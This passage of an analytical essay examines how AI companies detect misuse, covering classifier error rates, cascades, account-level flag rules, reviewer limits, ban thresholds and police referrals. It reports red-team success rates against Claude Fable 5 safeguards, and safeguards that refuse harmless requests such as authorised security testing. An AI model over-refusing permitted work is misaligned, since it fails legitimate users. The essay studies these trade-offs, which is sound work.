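Moving to the 1% setting raised the share of harmful chunks that Iris missed from 7% to 35%. Kimi K3's miss rate rose even more, partly because it gives whole-number scores. Many cases tie, so the team could not set the threshold exactly. On the calibration set, Kimi K3 flagged 23 harmless sessions and Iris flagged 38, although both had the same limit. Even the 1% setting allows ten times as many false positives as the detector in the example.

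The same thresholds gave very different results on other data. The 5% setting flagged 2.5% of Reflection AI's synthetic harmless sessions and 6.9% of the harmless sessions from deployment. On two sets from outside suppliers it flagged 9.6% and 19.3%, though the 19.3% figure is very uncertain. On SWE-chat, a collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, it flagged 0.56%, and the 1% setting flagged three sessions, or 0.09%. Iris would rarely flag a programmer who never works on security but might often flag a security worker.

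Recall also depended on the source of the sessions. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 92% of harmful sessions in the artificial data and flagged 0.2% of harmless ones. On data from deployment, it caught 73% and flagged 1.3%. A flag would multiply the odds of misuse by about 440 in the artificial data and by 55 in deployment, so a developer who tested only on artificial sessions would overestimate this multiplier eightfold.

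On isolated requests, Kimi K3 did better. The evaluation used 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions from CyberSecEval, a public test made by Meta. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 68% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless questions. Kimi K3 caught 58% but flagged only one harmless question (0.13%).

Iris also caught most of the recorded attacks that had defeated Beam's safeguards. At the 5% setting, it reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.3% to 0.6%. However, at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, and the automated attacker could not adapt to Iris because it had received no feedback from it.

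All of these error rates may be too favourable because the team excluded chunks that the labelling model did not label consistently. A monitor in live use has to score those chunks too, and they are probably among the hardest to classify.

### Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic

System cards rarely give a recall and a false positive rate from the same test, but OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, sent harmful and harmless biology requests to the model with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99% for Sol. The test counts evasive answers as refusals, so it measures the model and its safeguards together.

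Astra let through half as many harmful requests as GPT-5.6 Sol (17% versus 34%) but refused almost five times as many harmless ones (4.7% versus 1%). A refusal by GPT-5.6 Sol therefore multiplied the odds that a request was harmful by 66, compared with 18 for a refusal by Astra. Astra may still be the safer model, but its refusals are weaker evidence of misuse.

Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company sets the threshold for its cybersecurity classifiers low enough to block some requests it considers probably harmless. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

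This fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions, according to The Hacker News (2026), a figure that includes correct blocks and is therefore a ceiling on false positives. It is not directly comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, which is a share of exchanges rather than sessions. If sessions had 100 exchanges each and a classifier flagged 0.05% of exchanges independently, it would flag at least one exchange in about 4.9% of sessions. The two figures also cover different kinds of misuse, so comparing them does not reveal how much Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

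Fable 5's extra blocks came with better resistance to attacks. SC Media reported that in Anthropic's tests, the model's safeguards blocked every offensive cybersecurity task when nobody tried to evade them. Automated red-teamers that could take up to 400 turns, and go back a step when blocked, succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that most of these tasks were simple and did not represent real use.

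Three weeks after the release, Anthropic added a classifier aimed at one technique that outside researchers had reported. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% is recall for that technique and does not measure how many other attacks the classifier would catch.

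Anthropic later loosened some of these safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. If the mix of requests stayed the same, about 85% of the earlier blocks had stopped requests that Anthropic was now willing to answer. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide margin in cybersecurity but reduced false positives below their level at Fable 5's launch. The classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

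Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier is not intended to block that use. Anthropic's description of the Fable 5 safeguards lists penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) among the activities it intends to block until it can limit access to people it trusts. Blocking an authorised tester therefore counts as a correct decision, even though the tester means no harm.

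### Adding a second stage

Converting the published figures into the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of misuse makes them easier to compare. The last column of the table assumes one case in 100,000 is malicious. The rows use different data and units, so the table is not a ranking of the systems.

| Classifier and test | Recall | False positive rate | Odds multiplied by | Correct flags |
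|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary prompts | 91% | 0.3% | 305 | 1 in 330 |
| Selected Gemini probe, ordinary prompts | 91% | 0.7% | 131 | 1 in 770 |
| Iris, 1% setting, sessions | 80% | 1.0% | 82 | 1 in 1,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology requests | 83% | 4.7% | 18 | 1 in 5,700 |
| Iris, 5% setting, sessions | 94% | 5.4% | 17 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Selected Gemini probe, hard negatives | 91% | 6.7% | 14 | 1 in 7,300 |

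None of these classifiers comes close to the factor of about 100,000 needed for half of all flags to be correct at that prevalence. Developers therefore combine them in a *cascade*, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and a more compute-intensive one checks what the first has flagged.

In the example with 100 million accounts, the first detector flags 900 malicious accounts and 99,999 innocent ones. Suppose a second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, leaving 810 malicious accounts and 1,000 innocent ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, and reviewers have 1,810 accounts to examine instead of 100,899. The first stage multiplies the odds that a flagged account is malicious by 900 and the second by 90, for a combined factor of 81,000. Recall falls from 90% to 81% because the second stage discards 90 malicious accounts.

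A second stage cannot recover anything the first one missed. To avoid such misses, developers can set the first threshold very low, because a flag at that stage only triggers another check. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system finally flagged 0.05%. The second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received, close to the performance assumed in the example.

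However, a low first threshold sends more innocent accounts to the second stage. If the first stage in the example flagged 5.5% of innocent accounts in order to catch 99% of malicious ones, it would pass on 990 malicious accounts and about 5.5 million innocent ones. The same second stage would then flag 891 of the malicious accounts and about 55,000 of the innocent ones. Recall would rise to 89%, but precision would be only 1.6%.

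Cascades also save money. Kramár and colleagues accepted their probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. This design is less useful for protecting innocent users, because users with very high probe scores never get the second check.

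### When both stages flag the same innocent users

The 45% precision in the example depends on the second stage clearing 99% of the innocent users whom the first stage flagged. A second stage that clears 99% of all innocent users may do much worse on that group. The first stage has already cleared almost everyone who asks about recipes or homework, so the innocent users who remain are disproportionately virologists, security testers and others whose work resembles misuse. A second classifier is likely to flag them for the same reasons the first did.

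Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14.1% of hard negatives. If every innocent account that reached the second stage were a hard negative, a second stage that performed like Flash would keep about 14,100 of the 99,999 false flags instead of 1,000. With 810 true flags, precision would be 5.4%, not 45%. In the worst case, the second stage would keep every false flag and precision would be 0.8%. That is slightly lower than with no second stage, because the second stage would also have dropped 90 true flags.

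Agreement between the stages has the opposite effect on recall. If the second stage also flagged every malicious account the first had caught, recall would stay at 90% instead of falling to 81%. A cascade of two similar classifiers can therefore score well in a test on attacks and still fail to protect innocent users.

OpenAI's misuse monitor selects difficult cases by design. The first tier looks for conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, whether harmful or not, and the second tier is a reasoning model that decides whether a reply is too dangerous to show. Nearly all the innocent users who reach the second tier are discussing one of these subjects, so its false positive rate on general conversation would be a poor guide to how many of them it blocks.

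Developers try to make their safeguards fail in different ways. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training its classifiers, so that their errors are less correlated. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks. But they measured agreement on attempted attacks, so the result is evidence that the two miss different attacks and doesn't show whether they wrongly flag different people. To find that out, a company would have to sample innocent users whom the first stage flagged and count how many the second stage also flags.

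## How flags on messages become a case against an account

A classifier assesses a single exchange or conversation, but a ban applies to an account that may hold thousands of them. Companies therefore need a rule for combining flags into a judgement about the user. The simplest rule would be to act on any single flag, but even with a tiny error rate per exchange, false flags add up over months of use.

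Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the rate at which Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged queries in their shadow deployment. If each error is independent of the others, 22% of innocent users will have at least one false flag after 500 exchanges (1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰), and 63% will after 2,000. On a service with 100 million innocent users who each have 500 exchanges, a rule that acts on a single flag would catch 22 million of them.

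In practice, false positives cluster among users whose conversations resemble misuse, so fewer people get one than this calculation suggests, but some people get many.

### Requiring several flags

Suppose instead that the company acts only if the classifier flags at least three of a user's last 30 conversations, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's conversations. The chance of false flags on any particular three conversations is 0.0005³, and there are 4,060 ways to choose three conversations out of 30. Multiplying the two gives an ordinary user about a 5 in 10 million chance of reaching the threshold.

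A researcher whose work triggers the filter in 5% of conversations has a 19% chance of reaching three flags. That is about 370,000 times the ordinary user's chance, although the filter's error rate per conversation is only 100 times as high for the researcher.

The table shows what happens on a service with 100 million innocent users, if 100,000 of them are researchers like this one.

| Flags needed in 30 conversations | Ordinary users caught | Researchers caught | Researchers as a share of innocent users caught |
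|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 million | 78,500 | 5% |
| 2 | 10,800 | 44,600 | 81% |
| 3 | 50 | 18,800 | 99.7% |

Requiring three flags protects almost everyone who is flagged by chance. It does much less for people whose ordinary work looks like misuse, because they keep having similar conversations. If the company applied the rule to a new set of 30 conversations every month, it would catch 92% of these researchers at least once within a year.

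Systematic errors also affect people outside security and biology. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's system for grouping similar conversations, reports that the company's classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because the personal details looked like an attempt to track someone. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A careers adviser or someone who runs a weekly game could quickly collect three such flags.

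The three-flag rule also lowers recall. If an attacker has ten malicious conversations and the classifier catches half of all such conversations, the attacker has a 95% chance of reaching three flags. An attacker who needs only two conversations will not reach three flags, however good the classifier is, unless it also flags something harmless.

Flags also have to expire. An ordinary user with 3,000 conversations can expect 1.5 false flags, as many as the researcher can expect in 30. If the company counted flags over the life of the account, that user would have the same 19% chance of reaching three flags.

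### How companies combine flags

Dividing the flags by the amount of activity is one way to avoid penalising heavy use. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 Anthropic post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, mentions violation rates as a common way to identify harmful users. A rate doesn't help the researcher, whose 5% rate is high regardless of the number of conversations.

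Microsoft has published a scoring method for a tool that helps business customers find abusive users of their own products. The tool gives each user a weighted sum of the results from several classifiers and language model prompts, then lists either everyone above a threshold or the top N users (Qiyang, 2024, *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*). A top-N list limits reviewers' work, but it will contain N names even if nobody has misused the product.

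Microsoft also looks for signs of intent when it monitors customers, such as repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These attempts are more useful evidence than another flagged question about security flaws, because most people who ask those questions have no reason to attack the chatbot itself. However, some researchers also try to get around AI safeguards because their job is to test them.

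OpenAI has used accumulated flags to decide how closely to check an account. When GPT-5.6 was new, an OpenAI help page said that many risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity could trigger extra checks on every request from the account, whatever the subject. Once the checks reached ChatGPT, activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could affect ChatGPT too. New risky-looking requests could prolong the checks. A later version of the page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still describes extra checks but no longer mentions this trigger.

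According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke developers' access to some models when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If it can single out one user instead of the whole organisation, it cuts that person off only after human review and warnings.

### Adding up the evidence

A count of flags leaves out the conversations that the classifier did not flag, although they are evidence of innocence. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses both flagged and unflagged conversations. After each conversation, the company updates a score and either decides the case or waits for more evidence.

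The update is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the user is malicious, divided by its probability if the user is innocent. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the total represents the combined evidence:

score = sum of ln [P(result | malicious) / P(result | innocent)]

The company investigates or acts when the score reaches an upper bound and clears the user when it reaches a lower one. If α is the share of innocent users it is willing to accuse and β is the share of malicious users it is willing to miss, the bounds are approximately:

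upper bound = ln [(1 − β) / α]

lower bound = ln [β / (1 − α)]

Suppose the classifier flags 20% of a malicious user's conversations, many of which may be harmless, and 0.05% of an innocent user's. A flag adds ln(0.2/0.0005), or 5.99, to the score. A conversation without a flag adds ln(0.8/0.9995), or −0.22. If the company is willing to accuse one innocent user in a million and miss one malicious user in ten, the bounds are 13.7 and −2.3.

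Eleven unflagged conversations in a row would clear a new user. Reaching the upper bound would take at least three flags. Three would be enough if the user had no more than 19 unflagged conversations along the way and the score had not already fallen to the lower bound. When the test's assumptions hold, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer conversations on average.

An innocent user who has been flagged once is more likely than other innocent users to be flagged again, because the first flag makes it more likely that the user is a researcher, for whom flags are common. The test wrongly treats an innocent user's flags as independent of each other.

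If the flags were independent, each would multiply the odds of misuse by 400, and three would multiply them by 64 million. With one malicious user in 100,000, a user flagged in three conversations in a row would then have a 99.8% probability of being malicious.

Suppose that one innocent user in 1,000 is a researcher with a 5% false positive rate. The first flag multiplies the odds by 364, slightly less than before. But about 9% of innocent users with one flag are researchers, so an innocent user's chance of a second flag is 0.5% instead of 0.05%, and the second flag multiplies the odds by only 40. Among innocent users with two flags, 91% are researchers, so a third flag multiplies the odds by 4.4.

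Together, the three flags multiply the odds that the user is malicious by about 64,000, a thousandth of what the company calculated by assuming the flags were independent. The user is probably not malicious, because the probability is 39% rather than the company's 99.8%.

A company's monitoring can also make one flag depend on another. OpenAI gives its monitoring systems more context for users it considers high risk in cybersecurity. That may help it catch attacks spread over several conversations, but it also means that the systems assess a user with earlier flags differently from everyone else. If the wider context also makes false flags more likely, a user wrongly rated high risk could receive more of them, and these would seem to confirm the rating.

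A company could reduce the error by estimating how often innocent people in the same line of work trigger the classifier. For a known researcher in the example, a flag should multiply the odds by four, not 400. But researchers are hard to identify, since attackers can also claim to be researchers.

### Waiting before acting

The computer security paper *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes dealing with the base-rate problem through *waiting-time policies*, which set a delay between an alarm and the response.

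The paper derives the best delay with stochastic dynamic programming, a method for making a series of decisions under uncertainty when each choice affects later ones. Because the resulting policy is often hard to put into practice, the paper also proposes a "myopic" version. The companion paper *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) uses "myopic" for a policy that minimises expected cost in the current period, ignoring later ones. In simulations, the myopic waiting policy did better than "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of alarms, and better than a policy based on Bayes' theorem. These results depend on the assumed costs and behaviour, so they are weak evidence about how much an AI company would gain.

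OpenAI's seven-day rule for developers combines strikes with a waiting period between the warning and the loss of access. An innocent organisation can use that time to look for the cause, but an attacker can use it to carry on or move to another account.

Waiting helps most when false alarms are random, because they are unlikely to recur during the delay. But a virologist will go on asking about viruses and may keep triggering false alarms, so for users like this the delay is useful mainly as a chance to get other kinds of information. Microsoft, for example, usually lets customers explain or fix the problem before suspending them, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

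### What reviewers have time to read

Human review is the last filter before enforcement, and its capacity limits how many flags a company can act on. In the example with 100 million accounts, the detector flags 100,899 of them. If each takes ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 16,800 hours, or a month for 105 full-time staff. Reviewing only the 1,810 accounts left after the second classifier would take two people a month.

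A team of ten could review about 9,600 accounts a month, or roughly one in every 10,000 on the service. If the classifiers flag more than that, the company has to raise the threshold, review only a sample or let software make some of the decisions.

Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would have required some 1,300 people working eight hours a day without a day off. Staff are therefore very unlikely to have read the conversations behind most of these bans, though many, such as those for opening an account in an unsupported country, don't require anyone to read a conversation.

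### Alarm fatigue

Reviewers also have to stay alert when most of what they see is harmless. Axelsson predicted that security staff would stop caring about alarms if most of them were false. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks.

Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and only two disagreed. Some worked for large organisations that received over 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. One interviewee put the share of false alarms at 99%, adding that "we still have to look at them". These are impressions from a small, non-random sample, and the researchers did not measure how often tired analysts made mistakes.

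A 2013 attack on the US retailer Target shows what can happen when staff distrust an alarm. Attackers installed software to steal customers' card details. A new detection system raised an alarm, and the company's security team in Bangalore passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off the system's automatic deletion of malicious files. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this is common because security teams fear that a false alarm will disrupt the business.

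Most of the false positives that the interviewees complained about were what analysts called *benign triggers*, alarms that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. One analyst had a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm, and the analyst felt unable to turn the rule off.

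A dual-use researcher's flags are benign triggers too. The classifier may correctly detect an attack technique in a conversation, but the user has permission to try it. A network analyst can often find out whether such activity is authorized by asking a colleague or checking which machines belong to the security team, but someone reviewing a chatbot conversation may have only the user's word.

Fear of missing an attack can lead reviewers to report alarms they would otherwise dismiss. An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they reported many to be safe. If an AI company punished reviewers for missed attackers but not for wrongful bans, its reviewers would have a similar reason to confirm doubtful flags.

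In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases based on alarms from the analysts' own workplace. The analysts classified the alarms correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the true cause. More experienced or more confident analysts did not explain their decisions more accurately. The study covered only one workplace, and because the exercise was short, it measured the difficulty of the task more than the effect of fatigue.

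If an AI company's reviewers correctly judged 83% of malicious accounts and 83% of innocent ones, the share of their bans that were correct, or precision, would still depend heavily on the earlier filters. If they reviewed the 810 malicious and 1,000 innocent accounts left after the second classifier, they would ban 672 malicious users and 170 innocent ones, a precision of 80%. If they reviewed everything the first detector flagged, they would ban 747 malicious users and about 17,000 innocent ones, a precision of 4%.

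### AI reviewers

Boredom doesn't affect an AI reviewer's work, and a company can run as many copies as it can afford. By default, Microsoft may have language models review a sample of flagged material, and employees may step in when the automated review is unavailable or its results are too uncertain. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for customers who have opted out of human review.

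This arrangement reserves human review for cases that the AI classifies with low confidence. If a model labels an authorised security test as an attack and gives that label a high confidence score, the case may never reach a person. A company could find such mistakes by having staff also review a random sample of the high-confidence decisions.

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to prepare cases for human reviewers. Sumers and colleagues describe its use in monitoring Claude's ability to operate a computer, where the same click on a website could be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers. The model's report on a user can draw on summaries of hundreds of interactions, and it includes a harm rating and references to specific interactions.

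A reviewer first reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample helps protect innocent users, because the model is likely to have selected the most incriminating interactions.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm. At that rate, a report on 200 interactions would contain about eight unreliable summaries. Sumers and colleagues found the overall reports highly reliable but gave no error rate. They compared the model's harm ratings with the decisions of reviewers who had already read the model's report, so the two judgements were not independent.

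### Why Anthropic did not ban whole clusters

Clio looks for patterns across many users instead of examining one user in depth. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. The system then groups similar conversations into clusters and describes each cluster. For safety investigations, authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts.

In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation and removed them.

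Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic did not take automated enforcement action based solely on Clio clusters, because a problematic cluster might include people who had done nothing wrong. The model can misread slang or sarcasm, the grouping can put unusual conversations in the wrong cluster, and a cluster's description may not fit all its members. Clio also cannot establish what a user intended. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it identified the correct broad category 94% of the time. That is accurate enough for studying how people use Claude, but banning everyone in a cluster could wrongly ban users whose conversations were sorted incorrectly.

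The paper described this as Anthropic's current practice, not a permanent commitment, and there appears to be no later public statement on whether it still applies. Anthropic describes its enforcement in general terms as part automated and part human. Neither that description nor the paper rules out an automatic ban based on a classifier's flags.

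## Choosing the threshold and the penalty

Classifiers and reviewers can estimate how likely a user is to be malicious. Whether that estimate justifies a ban depends on how bad it would be to ban an innocent user and how bad it would be to leave a malicious one alone.

### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that the user is malicious, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent user, and C_FN the cost of failing to act against a malicious one. Acting does damage only if the user is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

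act if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful ban and a missed offender are equally bad, the company should ban a user who is more likely malicious than not. If missing an offender is nine times as bad as a wrongful ban, a 10% probability that the user is malicious is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as missing an offender, the probability needs to be 90%.

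A company can also use the rule in reverse to see what priorities a policy implies. In the example with 100 million accounts, the detector flags 111 innocent accounts for each malicious one. Banning everyone it flags makes sense only if missing one malicious user is worse than wrongly banning 111 people. After the second classifier, 1,000 innocent and 810 malicious accounts remain flagged, so banning them all makes sense if a miss is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful ban.

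### Where to stop on the ROC curve

Those ratios are averages over everyone flagged, which makes them the wrong basis for choosing the threshold. Lowering the threshold a little adds only the accounts just below it, which are less likely to be malicious than those already flagged.

Across the whole service, the expected cost per account is:

cost = prevalence × (1 − recall) × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × C_FP

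Lowering the threshold is worth it as long as the saving on missed offenders exceeds the added cost to innocent users. The two balance at the point on the ROC curve where:

slope = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (C_FP / C_FN)

The slope is the gain in recall divided by the rise in the false positive rate. It also equals the factor by which a score at the threshold multiplies the odds of misuse. By Bayes' theorem, a user with that score is malicious with probability C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), so the two rules give the same threshold.

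The table gives invented results for the example detector at four thresholds. The last column compares each row with the one above it, except the first row, which it compares with flagging nobody.

| False positive rate | Recall | Innocent accounts flagged | Malicious accounts flagged | Extra innocent accounts per extra malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 75% | 10,000 | 750 | 36 |
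| 0.1% | 90% | 100,000 | 900 | 600 |
| 1% | 97% | 1,000,000 | 970 | 12,900 |

Suppose the company thinks a miss is 300 times as bad as a wrongful action. The slope at the best point is then 99,999 / 300, or about 333. Raising the false positive rate from 0.001% to 0.01% gains 25 percentage points of recall, a slope of about 2,800, so it is worth doing. Raising it again to 0.1% gains only 15 points for ten times as many false positives, a slope of 167, so it is not worth doing. This second increase would catch 150 more malicious accounts, but would flag 600 more innocent accounts for each one. The company would miss this if it looked only at the average, which at 0.1% is 111 innocent accounts flagged for each malicious one, well below 300.

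Real detectors show the same diminishing returns. Moving the cyber probe Iris from its 1% setting to its 5% setting raised its session recall by 14 percentage points and its false positive rate by 4.4 points, a slope of only about 3. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, each extra harmful session caught would add about 32,000 false flags. A company might accept that if a flag only triggered another automated check.

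### Does catastrophic harm justify acting on weak evidence?

Missing the worst kinds of misuse could do far more harm than a wrongful ban. Someone who used a chatbot to make a pathogen might kill millions of people, while a wrongly banned user loses a subscription and perhaps some work. If the attack were ten million times as bad as the ban, the threshold under the rule would be a probability of one in ten million.

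By this reasoning, the company would have to ban all its users. In the example, one account in 100,000 is malicious overall, and about one in a million is malicious among the accounts the detector did not flag. Both rates are above the one-in-ten-million threshold for a ban. If these figures are right, they are a good argument for not offering the dangerous capability at all, but not for banning the particular people a weak classifier flagged.

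The mistake is to treat the whole harm as the cost of missing the user. Most people who want to commit a catastrophic attack would fail, even with help, and a ban would not stop all of the others. They could open another account, use a different company's model or carry on without one. The cost of a miss is therefore:

C_FN = harm × chance the user would have succeeded × chance the penalty would have stopped them

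If the user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding and the ban had a 1 in 10 chance of preventing it, the expected harm of a miss would fall from the equivalent of ten million wrongful bans to 100. The threshold for a ban would rise to a 1 in 101 chance that the account is malicious, or about 1%. The detector's precision of 0.9% is just below that, so a flag alone would not justify a ban. Of the accounts left after the second classifier, 45% are malicious, which is far enough above the threshold to justify banning them.

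Both chances are probably lower for the people a company catches than for malicious users in general, because skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection and those flagged will tend to be less competent. The estimated benefit of a ban should also include only the harm it prevents beyond what the company's other safeguards already prevent. If the model already refuses nearly every dangerous request, banning the person who made them prevents less harm.

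But the risk of catastrophe could still justify a ban. Nobody knows the chance of success to within a factor of ten, so the threshold depends on the average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The average is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the more pessimistic possibility. The threshold falls to 0.1%, and the detector's flags would justify a ban. That result depends on the 10% figure, which is a guess that no one can check.

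Instead of banning the account immediately, the company can block the dangerous output, which barely inconveniences an innocent user, and look more closely at the account before deciding on a harsher penalty. In the example, waiting for the second classifier would avoid banning about 99,000 innocent users but leave 90 malicious ones unbanned. An immediate ban would have to prevent a great deal of extra harm to justify banning that many innocent users.

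### A higher probability for each heavier penalty

When several penalties are available, the company should compare each one with the next lighter penalty rather than with doing nothing. The table uses invented units, in which a malicious user left alone would do an expected 1,000 units of harm, allowing for the chance that the user's attempt fails.

| Penalty | Cost to an innocent user | Harm prevented if the user is malicious | Probability needed, compared with doing nothing | Probability needed, compared with the next lighter penalty |
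|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked reply | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Warning | 5 | 600 | 0.8% | 4% |
| Suspension | 50 | 750 | 6% | 23% |
| Ban | 200 | 850 | 19% | 60% |
| Police report | 2,000 | 950 | 68% | 95% |

A ban does 150 more units of harm to an innocent user than a suspension does, and it prevents 100 more units of harm if the user is malicious. The company should therefore prefer the ban only when the probability that the user is malicious exceeds 150 / (150 + 100), or 60%. A ban becomes better than doing nothing at 19%, but at that probability a warning is better still.

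The required probability rises with each step because each step harms innocent users more than the last while adding little protection. On these figures, a flag from the example detector, which has 0.9% precision, would justify blocking replies. A flag confirmed by the second classifier (45% precision) would justify a suspension. If human reviewers then judged the account malicious, the probability that they were right would be about 80%, enough for a ban but not for a report to the police.

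The company can also lift a suspension if the user explains what they were doing, an advantage that the table leaves out. A ban that the company cannot reverse needs stronger evidence than one it can reverse quickly, which is closer to a suspension.

The order is not the same for every kind of misuse, though. A warning may prompt an attacker to be more careful, in which case it prevents less harm than a blocked reply and the company should skip it. If someone plans an attack that does not require a chatbot, a ban will do almost nothing to prevent it, and reporting them to the police might be the only action that helps.

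### How many police reports are correct

Unlike the other penalties, a police report has consequences that the company cannot control. The company can restore an account, but it cannot call off an investigation or make the police delete a file. The police could question an innocent person, search their home or take their phone and computer. People close to them may find out what they were suspected of.

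The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold would be a 10/11, or 91%, probability of guilt. However, Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, and a report to the police only opens an inquiry. Police often investigate people who are probably innocent, so a company could reasonably require less certainty to report someone than a court would to convict them.

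The best evidence about automated reports comes from child abuse images, which online services have been reporting for years. Many US companies send suspected cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes those concerning Germany to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 of these referrals, according to the German interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 (48%) were not.

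The share of relevant referrals has been fairly stable. According to Deutscher Bundestag (2025), a German parliamentary document, 89,336 referrals were relevant in 2023, about half of that year's total. Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 referrals a day in June 2026, and that only slightly more than half were relevant.

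Meister calls the remainder false reports, but they are not all necessarily false positives. An image can be legal in Germany and still break a company's rules or another country's law, in which case flagging it was not a software error. The distinction may not matter much to the person reported. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, complained to Meister that these reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular, whom the system is supposed to protect.

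A referral can also be "criminally relevant" without the person reported being guilty. Holger Münch, the BKA's president, said that the office had forwarded cases from the 2024 referrals to state authorities 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is about one for every 13 referrals, although one case may combine several. Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026), in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, a parliamentary question from the opposition party AfD, asked the government how many of the 106,353 relevant referrals had led to an investigation, a search, a charge or a conviction. Without those numbers, nobody outside the police can work out how often a report identifies an offender.

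BKA staff read referrals before passing them on, so many of the innocent people reported never hear from an officer, and a referral in the German system works more like a flag than a penalty. But this protection depends on how well staff check the material. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos, one of them apparently a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not looked at the videos, and they admitted the mistake only after Meister asked about it.

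AI companies should expect lower precision when they report planned violence than when they report known abuse images. Hash-matching can identify those images, but there is no database of sincere threats to match against. A reviewer has to decide whether a person who describes a shooting is planning one, writing a story or expressing anger that will pass.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

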